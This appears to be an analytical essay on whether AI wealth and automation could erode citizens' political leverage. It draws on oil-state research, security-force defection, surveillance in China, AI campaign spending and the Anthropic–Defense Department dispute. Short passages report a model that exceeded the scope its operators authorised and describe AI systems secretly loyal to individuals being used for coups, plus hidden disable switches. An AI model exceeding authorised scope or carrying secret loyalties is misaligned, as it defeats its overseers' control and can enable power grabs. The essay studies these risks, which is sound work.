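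Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats from mass movements. When Qaboos overthrew his father in 1970, Marxist rebels held much of the southern province of Dhofar and wanted to bring down the monarchy. He fought them with foreign help and built clinics, schools and roads. In a wider statistical comparison, Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers became more generous when they faced movements that aimed to take over the central government, but separatist rebels did not have the same effect. Equatorial Guinea's rulers never faced a comparable mass movement.

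This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites share wealth because they fear revolt. It also shows that a ruler can fear people whose taxes he does not need. But the threat in Oman led to clinics but not to votes, and Qaboos ruled until he died in 2020. Oman under Qaboos came closer than most countries to the test case, since the services were good and nobody could remove him.

The services outlasted the rebellion by decades, longer than fear of the rebels alone would explain. People come to expect schools and hospitals, and a ruler who closed them might provoke another revolt. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos dismissed ministers and promised 50,000 jobs. Omanis had some security because unrest could still frighten him, and residents facing an army of machines would not have that security.

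### Norway and the order of events

Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Its civil service worked well, corruption was low and newspapers scrutinized the government. Parliament put much of the oil money into a fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per resident. Tsui observes that Norwegian oil discoveries peaked in 1979 and that the country has not become less democratic since. He found that oil had essentially no effect on democracy in countries that were already democratic.

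Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked at twelve other countries one at a time. They compared each with a weighted mix of countries without large discoveries, chosen to match its political and economic record up to the year its discoveries peaked. They took any later difference in democracy as the effect of oil. On average, they estimated that democracy ended up 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Gabon also avoided the decline, because it happened to go through a period of political reform.

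These results suggest that institutions need to be in place before the money arrives. If a parliament already controls the budget, it can decide what to do with a windfall, but a dictator who gets the windfall first can use it to keep a parliament from gaining that control.

However, few democracies have faced a windfall as large as Kuwait's. In Ross's figures for 1995, fuel exports were worth about 46% of national income in Kuwait, 13% in Norway and 3% in Colombia. India was not among the 25 most reliant states. The most reliant established democracy on the list was Venezuela, at 19%, and it later became a dictatorship. Venezuela had many other problems, so one cannot blame oil alone, but its history makes it hard to claim that an existing democracy is always safe.

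### How far AI resembles oil

Oil states have always needed people to run the pumps, staff the ministries and guard the palace. The shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil money on the military, yet oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, and by the end of the year Iran had stopped exporting oil. He fled in January 1979. The most important way in which the AI case is worse is that labour-replacing AI would remove this kind of leverage.

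However, rulers can depend on workers without answering to them. Foreigners make up most of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the private-sector work, but they cannot vote and the governments can deport them.

Oil also has to be sold, usually abroad, so foreign governments can put pressure on an oil state by refusing to buy. A country whose machines produced most of what its rulers wanted would be less exposed to this pressure. It would probably still need chips, minerals or equipment from other countries, which could cut off these supplies. But foreign governments may have no interest in using this leverage on behalf of the country's citizens.

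Another difference is that oil runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) found in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* that governments become more democratic as production falls, presumably because rulers need their people's money again. Tsui suggested in 2011 that small and shrinking oil reserves might help explain why Egypt and Tunisia had removed their dictators relatively peacefully that year. Both countries later moved back towards one-man rule, so running out of oil does not guarantee lasting democracy.

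AI offers even less hope of such an ending. There is no reason to expect the income from AI as a whole to run out, though a particular company may lose its share when a rival builds a better system. A state that lived on that income might never need taxpayers again, which makes the AI case worse in the long run. However, data-centre chips need replacing every few years, and the constant need for investment gives investors and suppliers some influence over the state.

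Governments could seize the profits from oil because an oilfield cannot be moved. A finished data centre cannot be moved either, but the company that owns it can build the next one elsewhere, copy its software to another country and record its profits where taxes are low. Many governments may therefore be unable to collect much of the income from AI. The oil evidence implies that such a government would be less dangerous, since oil did not seem to protect dictators while foreign companies kept the profits. It would still need to tax its own people, which would give it more reason to listen to them. But if those people had also lost their jobs to AI, they could pay little tax, and the government might be too poor to help them.

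AI income goes first to companies, which can use it to influence governments before any government taxes it. Oil companies were once in the same position. When Iran nationalised a British company's oil in 1951, Britain organised a boycott, and two years later Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister responsible. Governments of oil-producing countries won most of their disputes with oil companies only after twenty more years and a large shift in the world oil market.

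Citizens might be better off with several companies that have separate incomes than with one ruler who has all the money, particularly if the companies compete and the state can still regulate them. They might also be worse off, because even a bad ruler has to claim to govern for the public, while a company's directors do not. The oil studies cannot settle this because they measure how democratic governments are, not how much power companies hold over them.

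Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which is better placed than many oil states were because it had elections, courts and a free press long before it had AI. Rich countries still get most of their revenue from other sources, and their legislatures have time to decide who will control the income from AI, as Norway's did with oil. China also has leading AI companies, but studies of oil in dictatorships are a more relevant guide there.

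Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because its institutions survived great wealth in a country that still needed its people to work. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and their taxes still provide a large share of the state's revenue. If the government had tried to keep the oil money for itself, they could have gone on strike or withheld their taxes as well as voted it out.

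## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse

A king with enough oil can do without taxpayers, but he still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and they may refuse his orders. Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, thought every ruler was in this position. He was surprised at how easily a few people govern so many, since "Force is always on the side of the governed", and he concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this applied even to tyrants, since a Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to win over the soldiers of his own guard.

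Hume used "opinion" to mean people's belief that a ruler has a right to rule and their sense that they are better off under the government than without it. He did not think fear could replace these beliefs. A tyrant can overpower very few people by himself, so anyone who fears him fears the others who will obey him. This argument would fail if the tyrant owned an army of obedient machines, because he could then frighten people without first persuading anybody.

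### Ruling without officials

The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that many early rulers sought consent because they had few officials. A ruler who doesn't know how much grain a village grows cannot tell how much to demand. If he asks for too little, he loses revenue, and if he asks for too much, people hide the crop or move away. A council of people who know the harvest can help him avoid both mistakes, but its members can refuse to help and will want something in return. Stasavage found such councils among the Huron of North America, in ancient Mesopotamia and in Greece. They were more likely in small societies that people could easily leave.

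Officials let a ruler find out for himself how much he can tax. Chinese emperors sent officials to survey land and record what it could produce, and in the eleventh century the Song dynasty collected roughly 10% of national income in tax. European kings around 1300 collected about 1%, by Stasavage's estimates. Unlike the emperors, these kings needed an assembly to approve their taxes, and this weakness is part of the reason parliaments took hold in Europe.

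Better maps, writing and record-keeping therefore helped rulers govern without consent, at least where they came before strong assemblies. In England, Parliament was well established before the state built a large bureaucracy, and Parliament kept control of the money. The order of events mattered there, as it did with Norway's oil.

However, a ruler with a bureaucracy still depends on its officials. An emperor who could ignore landowners relied on thousands of magistrates, so the power to refuse had moved from subjects to officials. Magistrates might take bribes or side with local families, which later dynasties tried to prevent by posting officials outside their home provinces.

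### When police and soldiers hold back

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and the violent ones 26%. The non-violent campaigns were also larger, with about 200,000 active members on average compared with 50,000. Campaigns were far more likely to win if some of the security forces changed sides or stopped obeying orders.

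Chenoweth and Stephan think larger crowds make defection more likely because they are more likely to include people the police know. Chenoweth describes a policeman in Belgrade who ignored an order to shoot at demonstrators in October 2000. He later explained that he knew his children would be in the crowd.

These figures do not prove that peaceful methods cause success. People may choose them more often against governments that are already weak, and soldiers may desert a ruler because they can see he is losing. But defection clearly matters, and it can happen very suddenly. A soldier who refuses alone can expect prison or worse, but a commander can hardly punish half a regiment, so each soldier has reason to wait until he thinks others will refuse too. An army can look completely loyal until many of its soldiers refuse at once.

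This is roughly what happened in Leipzig, East Germany, on 9 October 1989. The authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen to stop the weekly Monday demonstration. Hospitals had prepared for casualties, and a militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would use weapons if necessary. About 70,000 people marched anyway, several times as many as the week before. Some of the militiamen had stayed home. The conductor Kurt Masur and five other citizens, three of them local party officials, had issued an appeal for calm, which the city's loudspeakers broadcast.

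Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party leader, phoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, for instructions. Krenz said he would call back. With the crowd approaching, Hackenberg ordered his forces to hold back unless attacked, and by the time Krenz called to agree, the marchers had passed. Nine days later, the party removed its national leader, Erich Honecker, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

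The East German regime needed a long chain of people to start a massacre in Leipzig. No regiment mutinied, but too many people in that chain hesitated or wanted somebody else to take responsibility. The Soviet troops stationed in the country stayed in their barracks, so East Germany's leaders could not rely on them if their own forces did not act.

Four months earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and he spent years in prison. The army went in anyway and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Rulers can also recruit forces that have little in common with the crowd. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had hired many of its police from abroad, and in 2011 they suppressed a largely Shia protest movement that was enormous for such a small country.

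Non-violent campaigns have become less successful. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth put their success rate at about 65% in the 1990s but below 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8%. Average peak participation in non-violent campaigns had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and organisers relied more on marches and less on strikes. Governments had also learned to divide movements and avoid the public brutality that makes soldiers change sides. Most of this decline came too early to blame on advanced AI, so AI would weaken a check that was already becoming less effective.

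### Armies and taxes on the rich

Governments have also needed ordinary people to fight foreign enemies. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and Stasavage studied taxes in twenty countries over two centuries. They found that the mass armies of the two world wars led to heavy taxes on the rich, while giving poor people the vote did not by itself do so. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Rates rose much less in countries that did not mobilise for the First World War.

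Their explanation is about fairness. The state was forcing poorer men to risk their lives while some owners of capital profited from the war, so many people came to think the rich should make a comparable sacrifice by paying more tax. This argument gave soldiers a moral claim that other voters and politicians accepted, and it did not depend on soldiers threatening to stop fighting.

In a 2014 article with Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible by moving and feeding them, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. Many rich countries ended conscription before capable AI systems existed. Automated weapons could take the shift away from mass armies further, but the wartime argument for taxing the rich was already much weaker in those countries.

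### What machines could replace

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 180,000 informers in 1989, together roughly one for every sixty residents. Informers could lie, lose interest or warn a friend. Software that recognises faces and reads messages could watch more people with a small fraction of that staff. It could also watch the soldiers and police themselves. If each of them is waiting to see whether others will refuse, a ruler who reads their messages can remove the doubters before they find one another.

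Officials also have many chances to refuse more quietly. In 1972, President Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of about 200 political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and did nothing about it. If software chose the targets and carried out the investigations, a tax agency would have fewer people in Walters's position, and perhaps none who had to see the names.

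Officials sometimes refuse for bad reasons, though. For decades, registrars in the American South found ways to avoid registering Black voters, and a machine that applied the law exactly would have served those voters better. AI built to obey the law is attractive partly because it might both refuse Dean's request and register the voters.

Amodei worries about drone armies because fewer human decisions would come between an order to use force and a death. The person who presses the button can still refuse, but there may be only one such person, who is far from the crowd and knows nobody in it.

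### Protests and cameras in China

The best evidence on surveillance comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and matched them by place and date with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras to use with it.

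A growing city might have both more protests and more cameras without one causing the other. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but has little to do with police budgets. They found that weather that usually brought people out led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Unrest also brought the industry business, and the companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both police and private customers and became more likely to export.

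The study depends on news reports, which could miss more protests in places where officials control information tightly. Cameras may also work partly by helping ordinary police find people, in which case they do not replace the police. Cameras did not stop crowds from protesting against Covid restrictions in many Chinese cities in November 2022. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though police traced and questioned protesters. Surveillance probably makes protest riskier and rarer, but not impossible.

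The same researchers later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition technology from China, particularly in years when they had unrest at home. Governments can therefore use this technology against their own people without having developed it themselves.

### When a small group needs little help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, warned that a few leaders or company executives might seize power with AI systems that were loyal to them personally. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country now needs a great many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be, but that she expects this limit to disappear.

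If a coup needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. That chance rises to about 60% if the coup needs only ten people, and to 86% if it needs three. Real plotters choose helpers they trust and keep the rest in the dark, so large numbers protect people less than this suggests. But a coup still becomes much easier with each person the plotters can do without.

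Hadshar told Qureshi that she thinks organisations with large AI workforces are more likely to outmanoeuvre everyone else through deals and by influencing public opinion than to rely on robot armies. She also said that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, and that AI might help large numbers of people organise in their own interests. Her forecast therefore depends on AI becoming able to do nearly all human work, which makes it hard to test in advance.

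### Mechanics and disobedient machines

Automated forces would still depend on people for some time. Drones need fuel, spare parts and software updates, and data centres need electricity and new chips. Ukraine has used huge numbers of drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but it has also needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. A ruler who dismissed his infantry might still need technicians.

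This would preserve a check on the ruler, but it might not help the public much. A conscript army is drawn from all over the country, while a few hundred specialists could be well paid, closely watched and kept apart from everyone else. They might also use their position for their own benefit. The Praetorian Guard, whose loyalty interested Hume, murdered one emperor in AD 193 and auctioned the throne to the next.

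A would-be tyrant also cannot count on AI systems to obey. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had postponed the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators authorised. A ruler who relied on such a system for his safety would be taking a serious risk, and the machines in the test case, which obey whoever commands them, do not yet exist.

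But a system that exceeds its instructions is a poor substitute for a soldier with a conscience. The policeman in Belgrade disobeyed to spare people, whereas a malfunctioning weapon might kill more people than its commander wanted. The difficulty may also be temporary, because AI companies have strong commercial and safety reasons to make their systems follow instructions. If they succeed, the systems will also be more useful to a tyrant.

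### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Companies that supply AI can refuse too, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department told the company to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet wage such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

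Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic on 24 February 2026. He said the Department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of government work, or perhaps use emergency powers to force it to provide its services. Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it.

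Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On 27 August, a California court held that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and blocked the broader ban. The court noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion from defence contracts under another law.

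According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the Department to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at another agency. The majority did not require hostile intent by Anthropic, while the dissenting judge thought the law did. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about safety.

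Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of the latest reports, from late November, the exclusion from defence contracts was in force and the broader ban was blocked.

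Anthropic's refusal differed from a soldier's because the company could decline to sign a contract but could not stop an operation under way. Its two restrictions were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see what the Department did with Claude. The appeals judges worried more about the model itself. At a hearing in May, one called it "unpredictable" and another "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that refuses because of its training presents a commander with much the same problem as one that malfunctions. A government can therefore treat a moral limit as a defect, and the ruling gives it some legal support for doing so. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the ruling could apply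 to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims.

### Who authorised the refuser

Nobody elected Anthropic's executives to set limits on the American military. Trump raised this objection when he announced the ban, writing that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief. The objection is a good one, whatever one thinks of how he acted on it. Lazar holds that the right to exercise power must come from the people subject to it, and by that standard an elected government has a far better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Department, not private companies.

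Anthropic can reply that it was not deciding anything for the Department. A company that declines to sell something usually claims much less authority than one that gives orders, and it needs no public mandate. This is convincing as long as the buyer can go elsewhere, as Hegseth said he could. But then another company will supply the software, so the refusal does little to protect anyone from surveillance. If Anthropic had the only model good enough for the work, its refusal would be effective, but it would also amount to a veto over an elected government. The more effective a company's refusal would be, the more the company needs the kind of authorisation that Anthropic lacked.

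Soldiers have no mandate from voters either, but their refusal works only when many of them take part. In a conscript army, that makes refusal a very rough test of what the public will tolerate. Soldiers are also legally required to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Anthropic, by contrast, was refusing uses that the Department said would be lawful, and a handful of people could make that decision.

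The best defence of the company is that the law had not caught up with the technology. If so, Congress could decide what surveillance and which weapons to allow, which would give the restrictions an authority that a company cannot. Until it does, a public refusal has some merit, because voters can judge it and courts can review it. Hadshar raises the possibility that a well-meaning company might instead build in a secret way to disable its systems if a government tries to seize power with them. Audits that detect secret loyalties would protect the public from a coup by the company, but they would also remove this defence against a coup by the government. A secret veto would be harder to justify than Anthropic's open one, because nobody outside the company could know it existed or object to how the company meant to use it.

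Commercial pressure may also make such refusals less common. Anthropic says its exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November, and some of its new shareholders may well want it to take the contracts.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal. If enough engineers at every supplier refused to build a system for mass surveillance, the Department would have nobody to buy it from, and many people would have made the decision instead of a few executives. That would work only while the companies still needed engineers to build it.

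## How AI wealth becomes political power

People can lose political power by becoming less useful to their rulers, or while they are still useful, if somebody else becomes rich enough to outbid them for political influence. The owners of AI companies can spend money on politics before machines replace workers, and many of them have started.

### How large the fortunes are

Nobody knows exactly how much the richest people own. The bank UBS (2026) estimates the total wealth of the world's billionaires once a year. Forbes and Bloomberg estimate the largest fortunes daily, mostly by multiplying the number of shares a person holds by the latest share price. The table combines the UBS total with Forbes figures for 1 December from Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). Company values are from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*,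 which covers the day in November when Anthropic's shares began trading.

| | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| The world's 3,302 billionaires | $19.7 trillion | Estimate |
| The ten richest people | $2.8 trillion | Estimate |
| Elon Musk, the richest | $890 billion | Estimate |
| Nvidia, which designs AI chips | $3.6 trillion | Share price |
| SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company | about $1.95 trillion | Share price |
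| Anthropic | about $1.75 trillion | Share price |

Eight of the ten people on a Bloomberg list from 12 November made their money in technology. According to IBTimes Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026), they had about $2.6 trillion together. Only part of that comes from AI, since Jeff Bezos's fortune is mostly Amazon shares and Elon Musk also sells cars and rockets. Billionaires who back what UBS calls moonshots hold $5.6 trillion. UBS attributes nearly 40% of that, or about $2.2 trillion, to AI, but the bank decides what counts as a moonshot.

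Estimates of Elon Musk's wealth change quickly. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) reported that he had more than $1 trillion in early October. Forbes put his wealth at $817 billion on 25 November and $890 billion six days later. He could not turn all of this into cash, because selling so many shares would push the price down. But an owner can borrow against shares without selling them, and shares usually carry votes. Dario Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the initial public offering price.

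### Who owns the computers

The computers that run AI also belong to a few companies. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63% of the world market for cloud computing in mid-2025. Anthropic has promised nearly $900 billion to suppliers of computing power, including Amazon and Google. That is almost four times the roughly $230 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent on buildings and equipment in 2024. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of its revenue.

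Some of these suppliers are also investors. The Korea Times lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. A newcomer building a comparable system would probably have to rent computers from a rival.

*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper not yet peer reviewed, argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. A small software company can adapt to a new law by rewriting its product, but a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres,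 as Anthropic does, could be ruined by a rule that delays its product for a year. The paper is more cautious about jobs because it finds that models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable to AI. It expects the combined effects on labour and capital to strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt new policies.

### Kurz on private power

Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, argues more generally in *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* that capitalism supports democracy only where public policy keeps private power in check. A company that invents something starts with a monopoly, because a patent or a head start keeps competitors out. Kurz thinks this monopoly tends to last unless the government acts, since the company can buy its rivals and patent one improvement after another. It can also spend some of its profits to keep the government from acting. Workers whose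 skills have lost their value see that democracy has not protected them, and some turn to politicians who would weaken it.

In a 2017 paper, Kurz tried to measure this power by comparing what companies are worth with what they have built or bought. If a company owns $20 billion of capital and investors value it at $100 billion, he attributes the other $80 billion mainly to market power. He calculated that this surplus made up 79% of the value of the American stock market in 2015.

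The measure probably overstates monopoly power, because the surplus also includes the value of skilled staff, good research and investors' hopes. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion largely reflects hopes for profits that it may never earn, and the company has strong competitors. But Kurz's political argument depends little on the source of the surplus, because a founder can spend a fortune that comes from investors' optimism as easily as one that comes from monopoly, at least until the share price falls.

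### Campaign money in 2026

American law limits what a donor may give to a candidate. Since 2010, however, groups known as super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, people who had made their money in AI and other technology funded two rival networks of these groups. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results shortly after the vote:

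| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation of AI | Stricter regulation of AI |
| Donors include | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

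The first network's success rate was high partly because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party could win.

The industry did badly in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the super PACs of the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a known result. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Musk spent more than $445 million of his own money on the elections. About $224 million of it went to help Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races there, according to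 Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

The Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to anger about data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centre construction, a direct form of control over an industry that needs land, water and electricity in particular places.

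### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's AI law and was running for Congress. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much spent on his side, which complicates the common claim that the race proves what AI money can do.

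Leading the Future's victory also cost it donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give the network another $25 million, and its only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. The two networks then largely avoided contested races.

The effect of this money is hard to measure. Donors back likely winners as well as candidates in trouble, so election results alone don't show what the money did. Musk's candidates in Texas might have lost by more without him. Money can also have an effect without being spent, if a legislator drops a bill because she fears an advertising campaign. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress are now more afraid of voters than of the AI industry. One example in support of his view is Byron Donalds, the newly elected governor of Florida. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting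 him, and he then came out for state regulations that its donors oppose.

The industry's opponents still have a harder task than the industry. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that a law regulating AI needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to block such a law therefore needs only 41 of the 100 senators, so it can succeed even if its candidates lose many elections. Companies also lobby Congress between elections, when fewer voters are paying attention. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024.

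Musk can also afford to back losing campaigns. His $445 million was about 0.05% of his fortune, the same share as $97 for the typical American household, which had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022. A donor that rich can spend as much again in two years, while a trade union that spent all its money on a losing campaign would first have to rebuild its funds.

Because the two networks competed, voters heard funded arguments both for and against strict rules, which was better than hearing a single position from a rich, united industry. But people in the AI industry funded both networks, and both want the technology to go ahead. Voters who think nobody should build such systems had no group with comparable funding to represent them.

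### Satellites, clouds and army software

A government can resist a donor more easily than it can resist a company whose equipment it relies on. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled part of the satellite network that Ukraine's army used, and Musk's Starlink satellites soon became essential to the country's defence. Later that year, Ukraine asked him to extend coverage to the coast of Crimea so it could attack the Russian fleet there with drone boats. He refused, and later said he had not wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. A person can find that reason sensible and still be alarmed that the decision was his. In 2023, the US Defense Department signed its own contract for Starlink's services in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over them.

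In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle that regularly took astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. Trump did not cancel the contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed them and judged most to be critical. Each man could have hurt the other badly, because the government relied on SpaceX and SpaceX earned billions of dollars from the government.

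Cloud companies have carried out such threats. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon. The Pentagon could likewise go to a competitor when Anthropic refused its terms.

The more an organisation relies on one supplier, the harder it is to switch. In August 2025, the US Army combined 75 contracts for software from Palantir, a data analysis company, into one agreement that can last up to ten years and be worth up to $10 billion. The Army expected to save money, and it may well. But if its planning, supplies and intelligence all run on Palantir's software, switching would mean moving the data and retraining thousands of soldiers, perhaps during a war. That difficulty could let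 Palantir ask for better terms without making any threats.

Governments keep the legal power to requisition equipment or nationalise a company. That power was very useful when a government could send its own engineers into a railway yard, but it is less useful if only the company's staff know how to run its AI system, since they might be abroad or unwilling to help.

### Newspapers and feeds

Some of the richest people also control the social networks and news outlets where voters learn about politics. Musk owns the social network X, Mark Zuckerberg controls Facebook and Instagram, and Bezos owns the Washington Post. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, helped his son David with the merger that gave David control of Paramount, which owns the CBS television network. Nairametrics reports that the merger was followed by a $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery,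 whose channels included CNN.

A newspaper's owner can decide what it publishes. In October 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, Jeff Bezos stopped the Washington Post from publishing an endorsement of Kamala Harris that its editorial writers had prepared. He said that endorsements make readers distrust newspapers. More than 250,000 readers cancelled their subscriptions, which hurt the paper but made almost no difference to Bezos's wealth. Newspaper owners once had to worry about losing readers because the paper was their business, but an owner whose money comes from somewhere else can ignore such losses for much longer.

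A social network's owner can influence people less visibly by changing which posts they see. Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya tested this in 2023 with nearly 5,000 American users of X. For seven weeks, some users saw posts in chronological order and others saw posts chosen by X's algorithm. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Switching the algorithm off did not move users back, apparently because they had started following conservative activists and kept following them.

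The experiment shows that whoever controls the feed can change some political opinions without users' knowledge, and companies that run chatbots have a similar opportunity. It does not show that Musk designed the algorithm to have this effect. An algorithm that picks whatever keeps people reading could produce it by accident. People can still leave X or read something else, and the 2026 results suggest that owning so many channels did not win the public over to AI.

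### Growth and the threat to leave

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that businesses have influence even when they don't lobby. In a market economy, private owners decide whether to invest, and voters punish a government when jobs disappear. Officials who want to stay in office will therefore avoid frightening those owners. No one has to bribe officials to do this, and they may think of it as ordinary good sense.

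AI investment has made the problem worse. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only about 4% of the economy. He cautioned that growth would not have been close to zero without this investment, because lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries. Even so, a president who slowed data centre construction would take a visible risk for a benefit that voters might never notice.

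States and cities compete for the same investment. Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state legislature's auditors put the cost at $928 million in 2023. A state that ended such an exemption alone might lose the next data centre to a neighbour.

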